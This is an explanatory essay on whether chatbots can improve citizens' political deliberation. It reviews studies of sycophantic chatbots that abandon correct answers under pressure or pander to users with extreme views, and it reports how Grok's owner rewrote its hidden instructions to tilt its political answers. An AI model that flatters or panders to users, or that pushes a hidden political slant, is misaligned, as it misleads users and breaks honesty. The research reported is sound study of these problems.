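The LLMs' discussions looked about as good as people's, but did much less to make choices consistent with reasons. The index that measures this consistency rose only slightly, and the rise may be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval ran from −0.004 to 0.076. The LLMs did best on a practical question about a bridge in Fremantle, Australia. Their index fell on Swiss healthcare reform and on begging in the Swedish city of Uppsala. In the transcripts, they rarely defended positions that were truly incompatible.

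Copies of one model with the same instructions unsurprisingly gave similar answers, but mixing models from different companies raised the average distance only to about 9.5. Flechtner also ran 60 discussions in which each LLM took on a viewpoint drawn from real participants' answers. This raised the distance to 27.7, well above the human level, but the index still didn't improve. That pilot covered only three topics and two models. The comparison with people is also uneven because citizens' assemblies give members much more than two rounds of discussion. Newer models may do better, although in a separate study of 54 LLMs that Flechtner cites, newer and larger models didn't consistently come closer to people's reasoning.

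Flechtner concludes that LLMs can serve as tools for people who deliberate, for example by prompting them to reflect, but that nobody should treat them as members of the discussion. On this view, people should not argue with an LLM or try to convince it. That seems too strict, because a voter can try to answer a chatbot's case against the bus tax without believing that it has a view to change, just as a chess player can practise against a computer without caring whether it wants to win. The results count mainly against replacing citizens with simulated ones. They are little evidence of what a citizen gains from practising with a chatbot, because no people took part in these discussions.

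## Who would use a challenging chatbot and who would control it

Suppose a city builds a good chatbot for rehearsing arguments about the bus tax. It will help very few voters if most prefer a chatbot that agrees with them. It could also do harm if the mayor's office can rewrite its instructions the week before the vote.

### Accuracy and approval

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. An "objective" version had instructions to judge claims on their merits and to hold its position unless the user offered evidence or a good reason. Another version was mildly sycophantic, a third was strongly sycophantic, and the ordinary version had no special instructions. The researchers asked each version factual questions and then pressed it repeatedly to accept a different answer. Separately, 200 people each used one version to discuss three proposals: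 stronger content moderation on social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics.

| Version | Correct answers after pressure | Discussions after which opinion was more extreme | Discussions after which confidence was lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | 19.0% | 13.9% |
| Ordinary | 59.6% | 28.3% | 3.6% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | 28.0% | 7.0% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | 26.4% | 9.7% |

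The objective version held up best under pressure but got the worst ratings. On five-point scales, people gave it 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the ordinary version. They also found it less respectful than any other version. The sycophantic versions flattered people more than the ordinary one did but scored no higher on any of these measures.

People changed their opinion in about 37% of discussions, with no clear difference between versions. The objective version was more likely than the ordinary one to leave people less confident, but the evidence for differences in confidence weakened after Naveed and Fain corrected for the number of tests they ran (p = 0.056). Some loss of confidence may be a good sign when people use a chatbot to deliberate, but it is probably not pleasant for them.

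Naveed and Fain measured accuracy on factual questions and approval in discussions of policy, so participants never chose between a true answer and a flattering one. Their results therefore don't show that people prefer wrong answers. The instructions also changed how the chatbot spoke, not only how often it agreed, and people may have disliked its manner.

### How much agreement people want

Other studies seem to conflict on whether users want more sycophancy. Rathje and colleagues found that participants preferred sycophantic chatbots to disagreeable ones, while Conlon and Schwardmann found that participants didn't want extra sycophancy. Naveed and Fain found both patterns in one experiment, which supports the idea that ordinary chatbots already agree with users about as much as users like.

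In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people briefly discussed a personal problem with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, all unlabelled. When asked which one they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, mostly because they felt it understood them best or was easiest to talk to. This may overstate the appetite for sycophancy, because none of the three was an ordinary chatbot. The researchers used a second model to remove validating language from the neutral chatbot's replies, so people who wanted a normal amount of warmth could get it only from the sycophantic one. People may also want less sympathy when discussing a policy such as a sales tax than when discussing a personal problem.

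The preference may have a downside that people don't see when they choose. In another of these experiments, 1,364 people either discussed personal matters with one of the chatbots over three weeks or had no chatbot. Users of the sycophantic chatbot ended up slightly less satisfied with their real-life social interactions than users of the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). This somewhat supports the worry that comfortable conversations with AI make people less patient with each other, though it concerns friends and family rather than political opponents.

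A challenging chatbot might work better if designers kept its objections but had it show interest in the user's reasons. In the experiments by Hruschka and Appel, people whose chatbot argued against them but also listened actively were more willing to talk again with someone who disagreed, whether human or AI. Enthusiasm may also help, since it was associated with higher trust in the study by Rehani and colleagues.

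Some people already want chatbots to agree with them less. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examines what ChatGPT users write about the chatbot's flattery. One user complained, "I can't trust its evaluation," but only about 1.3% of the discussions mentioned a loss of trust. Other users valued the validation as a form of support.

### Who would choose to be challenged

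*In Search of Vivid Deliberation or Reinforcing Echo* reports three studies of political conversations with ChatGPT, which found only limited evidence that people's prompts favoured their own side. But people rated answers that contradicted their views as the least credible, and then looked for more information that supported those views. When they could pick arguments from a preview, they picked more that they agreed with. People with more intellectual humility, meaning a readiness to accept that they might be wrong, were more open to diverse information, but they are also the least likely to need a chatbot to remind them that they might be wrong.

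*Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025) found a similar pattern among 1,850 Germans who read about organised group discussions and said how interested they would be in joining. People who enjoy hard thinking and people interested in politics were keener, whether humans or AI ran the discussion. Income and education made no clear difference. Having an AI do tasks such as summarising arguments lowered interest by about 0.15 standard deviations on average, but not among people who already thought well of AI. The survey asked about hypothetical group events, so it is only indirect evidence about private chatbots.

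An AI that argues for the other side may be at a disadvantage both because it is an AI and because of the side it takes. Zoizner and colleagues (2025) found that people judged news attributed to AI as negatively as news from the opposing side.

Even if a challenging chatbot improves the reasoning of everyone who uses it, most of the possible benefit could be lost when people choose for themselves whether to use it. In an invented example, 20 of 100 voters already examine their opinions, and 12 of them use the chatbot. Only eight of the other 80 do. If each conversation improves reasoning by one unit for a voter who already examines their opinions and by five units for any other voter, the total gain is 12 × 1 + 8 × 5 = 52 units. If all 100 voters used the chatbot, the gain would be 20 × 1 + 80 × 5 = 420 units.

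The people who most need a challenging chatbot may well respond to one if they use it. In the Stanford experiments on Socratic dialogue, people who rarely talked to supporters of the other party moderated their views the most. But the researchers paid them to take part, and no experiment has shown whether they would use such a chatbot unprompted.

### Where a political position can enter

Even a chatbot that people like and use could favour somebody's position. The main points where this can happen are in different hands.

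| Point of entry | How it can tilt answers | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Some views appear more often, or in better-argued forms | The developer, which selects and filters the text |
| Human ratings | Raters reward answers they find agreeable or fair | The developer, which writes the rating guidelines, and the raters |
| Written rules | A rule settles which questions count as contested | The company's policy staff and management |
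| Hidden instructions | A few sentences tell the model whom to trust or what to emphasise | The company, or a business that builds its own chatbot on the model |
| Personalisation | The chatbot adapts to opinions it has stored or guessed | The company, which designs the memory, and users if they can switch it off |
| Advertising | The need for revenue favours answers that keep people talking | The company's management, under pressure from advertisers |

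Developers have some control over how much human ratings favor flattery, because it depends on how they collect the ratings. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three collections of human ratings and found that people preferred validating answers only somewhat on average, often when agreement was appropriate. The preference varied with the subject and with the instructions to raters.

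Developers also choose whether a chatbot will take a position. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) tested systems from six companies in 7,500 conversations. A scripted user revealed a randomly assigned political identity through small talk, asked for the system's position and then pressed it twice. On abortion, GPT adapted its position to every kind of user, and Google's Gemma refused them all. Claude answered 35% of strongly conservative users and almost nobody else, though it didn't adopt their views. Grok accommodated only conservatives. All six systems accommodated users on whether pineapple belongs on pizza, so the restraint some showed on abortion was a matter of policy, not inability.

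Personalisation could matter most for people with extreme political views. *AI Pandering* tested ChatGPT using invented political personas and found that the chatbot pandered most to the extreme ones, early in the conversation. Sometimes it went on to encourage real-world action.

Timoneda points out that developers disclose only part of this process. Someone who notices a slant in a chatbot's answers usually can't tell whether it came from the training data, the raters or a recently added instruction.

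### Grok in 2025

The best-documented case of an owner changing a chatbot's politics involves Grok, which belongs to Elon Musk's company xAI and answers questions on the social network X. The changes were to its system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before each conversation and users don't normally see.

In May 2025, Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Its maker, xAI, blamed an employee's "unauthorized modification," which directed Grok to give a specific answer on a political topic, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday. The company promised reforms and began publishing Grok's system prompts.

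Later changes were official. In June, after a user complained that Grok had called right-wing violence deadlier, Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it. In early July, xAI told Grok to assume that subjective media viewpoints are biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims that it could substantiate. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) describes how users soon reported a shift to the right, including one who said Grok had told them that electing more Democrats would be detrimental.

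Anecdotes like this could reflect chance or an update to the model. The New York Times therefore put the same 41 political questions to Grok under the system prompts that xAI had used at different times. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* reports that by 11 July, changes to the prompts had moved more than half of the answers to the right, especially on government and the economy. Asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to say under the May prompt but named the left under the July one. A version for businesses without these prompts gave much more neutral answers.

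This is good evidence that a few sentences from the owner changed the answers, although it doesn't measure whether they changed anyone's opinion. It also shows that system prompts give owners only imprecise control. Grok still leaned left on abortion and discrimination, and it praised Hitler after xAI told it to be politically incorrect. xAI apologised and temporarily withdrew the instruction.

Other changes are harder to notice. Timoneda found that Grok 3 accommodated both liberals and conservatives on abortion, while Grok 4.3 accommodated only conservatives. A test that averaged Grok's answers across users would have missed the change.

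### What could keep a chatbot honest

When a company publishes its rules for a chatbot, users and journalists can hold the company to them. OpenAI publishes its Model Spec, described in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) as its formal framework for how models behave. Under these rules, models should not be sycophantic and, according to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, should avoid steering users with an agenda. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to give balanced information on contested political questions and generally not to volunteer its own opinions. Anthropic uses the constitution at several stages of training and says that publishing it lets people tell intended behaviour from unintended.

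Publication costs little money but can embarrass the company. In the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany, a legal scholar, notes that the constitution openly gives Anthropic's interests general precedence over users' interests. He also finds that many parts are broad principles rather than clear rules.

The main weakness is that published rules may not match how a chatbot behaves with users. Anthropic concedes that Claude might not always live up to the constitution. Businesses that build on OpenAI's models can override most of the Model Spec's guidelines. The companies can also rewrite their rules, and *Open Problems With Claude’s Constitution* points out that the constitution doesn't specify who must approve changes.

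Outside testing checks behaviour directly. An audit with scripted users, like Timoneda's, is fairly cheap to repeat whenever a company releases a new model, but it measures only what the chatbot writes. To measure influence, researchers have to recruit people, and DeliberationBench needed about 4,000. By the time such a study ends, the company may have replaced the models. Testers also can't make a company act on the results. A sensible compromise would be to run a scripted audit of every release and save the experiments with people for major changes.

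Another approach is to show replies from several personas at once instead of a single answer, as Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues (2026) propose in *Beyond the Monolithic Interface*. A question about the bus tax might bring up replies from a shopkeeper, a bus rider and an economist, and the user would have to compare them. This needs only one model, so it is cheap to build, but users have more to read. Whoever chooses the personas still decides which views are included. The personas may also make much the same arguments, a risk shared by Delacroix's proposal to show answers from several models. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that developers have mostly evaluated pluralistic systems with automated scores or expert ratings, and rarely with ordinary users.

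A publicly owned chatbot would be free of pressure from advertisers and private owners. A national library or a civic education agency could run one, and Switzerland's public universities have already released an open model, Apertus, that others can inspect and build on. Taxpayers would have to fund the computing and the staff. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, argues that democratic institutions lack the capacity to govern AI in deliberation. NCDD's *What Carnegie California Says About AI's Role in Public Deliberation* lists staffing, procurement rules, the ability to audit systems and shared standards among the gaps. Public ownership also gives the government of the day a reason to interfere. The mayor who wants the bus tax to pass shouldn't control the chatbot that discusses it, so a public chatbot would need at least the kind of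 independence that good public broadcasters have.

The simplest remedy is a setting that lets users make a chatbot more challenging. It would cost almost nothing, but the people who would gain most from it might never switch it on. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that offering a choice of styles is unlikely to be enough and that developers need to change the models. A company could instead have its chatbot mildly challenge political opinions by default and let users turn this off. This would be the kind of nudge Koralus worries about, though an unusually visible one if the chatbot explained it. Naveed and Fain's ratings suggest that the first company to try it would risk annoying its users.

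### What the law covers

The European Union's AI Act bans some manipulation by AI. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It covers a system only if all of these conditions hold:

1. The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. The aim or the effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
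3. People make a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
4. The decision causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

A campaign chatbot that gives voters eight true facts against the bus tax and none in favour probably doesn't meet the first condition. One instructed to lie about the end date could meet the first three. But the Act's preamble describes significant harm mainly as harm to health and financial interests, and it isn't clear that a changed vote on a half-cent tax would qualify. The ban is even less likely to cover ordinary sycophancy, because nobody may have intended it. The ban therefore covers extreme cases but not most of the influence in the experiments.

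Another part of the Act classes systems intended to influence elections or voting as high-risk, which doesn't ban them but imposes duties such as risk management and human oversight. A general-purpose chatbot that happens to influence voters is not obviously "intended" to do so.

The EU's Digital Services Act mainly regulates services that carry or organise other people's content, so a chatbot that writes its own answers is hard to classify under it. The Act's strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated. Their operators must assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks to civic discourse and elections. X is a designated platform, so these duties can cover Grok's role on it. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation that covers Grok, prompted largely by sexualised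 images. The duties can also apply to a chatbot with a search function if the Commission designates it as a search engine. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function in 2025.

The American order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which President Trump signed in July 2025, requires federal agencies to buy only LLMs that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into the answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order doesn't regulate public chatbots, although a company that sells the same model to the government and the public might change it for both. The order also names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma, and a different president could name something else.

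### Free speech on both sides

In *Free to Speak, Not to Listen* (Blog of the APA, 2026), the philosopher Étienne Brown considers whether a government could go further and require every political chatbot to be balanced. One objection is that such a law would violate the company's freedom of speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice*, the US Supreme Court reasoned that social media platforms make expressive choices when they decide which posts to show, and training a chatbot to answer in a certain way seems at least as expressive. But conduct usually counts as expressive only if its audience would recognise a message in it, and users may not think that the company is speaking to them when a chatbot declines a request.

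Users have an interest too, because freedom of expression is often understood to include a right to receive information. If that right means governments should not interfere, a balance law violates it by keeping people from a partisan chatbot they want to use. If it means citizens are entitled to be well informed, Brown notes, it may instead require the government to make sure they hear several sides.

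The practical danger is that officials would decide what counts as balanced. Government pressure can work even without a law. Jacob Mchangama, who opposes government censorship of chatbots, describes a US Senate hearing at which Senator Marsha Blackburn was outraged that Google's Gemma had made up defamatory stories about her and a conservative activist. When a Google executive explained that LLMs sometimes produce false information, Blackburn told the executive to "shut it down". Google disabled consumer access to the model the next day. Blackburn had a real grievance, but a politician with a weaker one could apply the same pressure over an unwelcome answer about a tax.

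Requiring companies to publish system prompts and allow outside testing would be easier to defend than requiring their chatbots to be balanced. It would leave partisan chatbots available and help users recognise them, so it is compatible with either view of the right to information. American companies could still challenge it as compelled speech.
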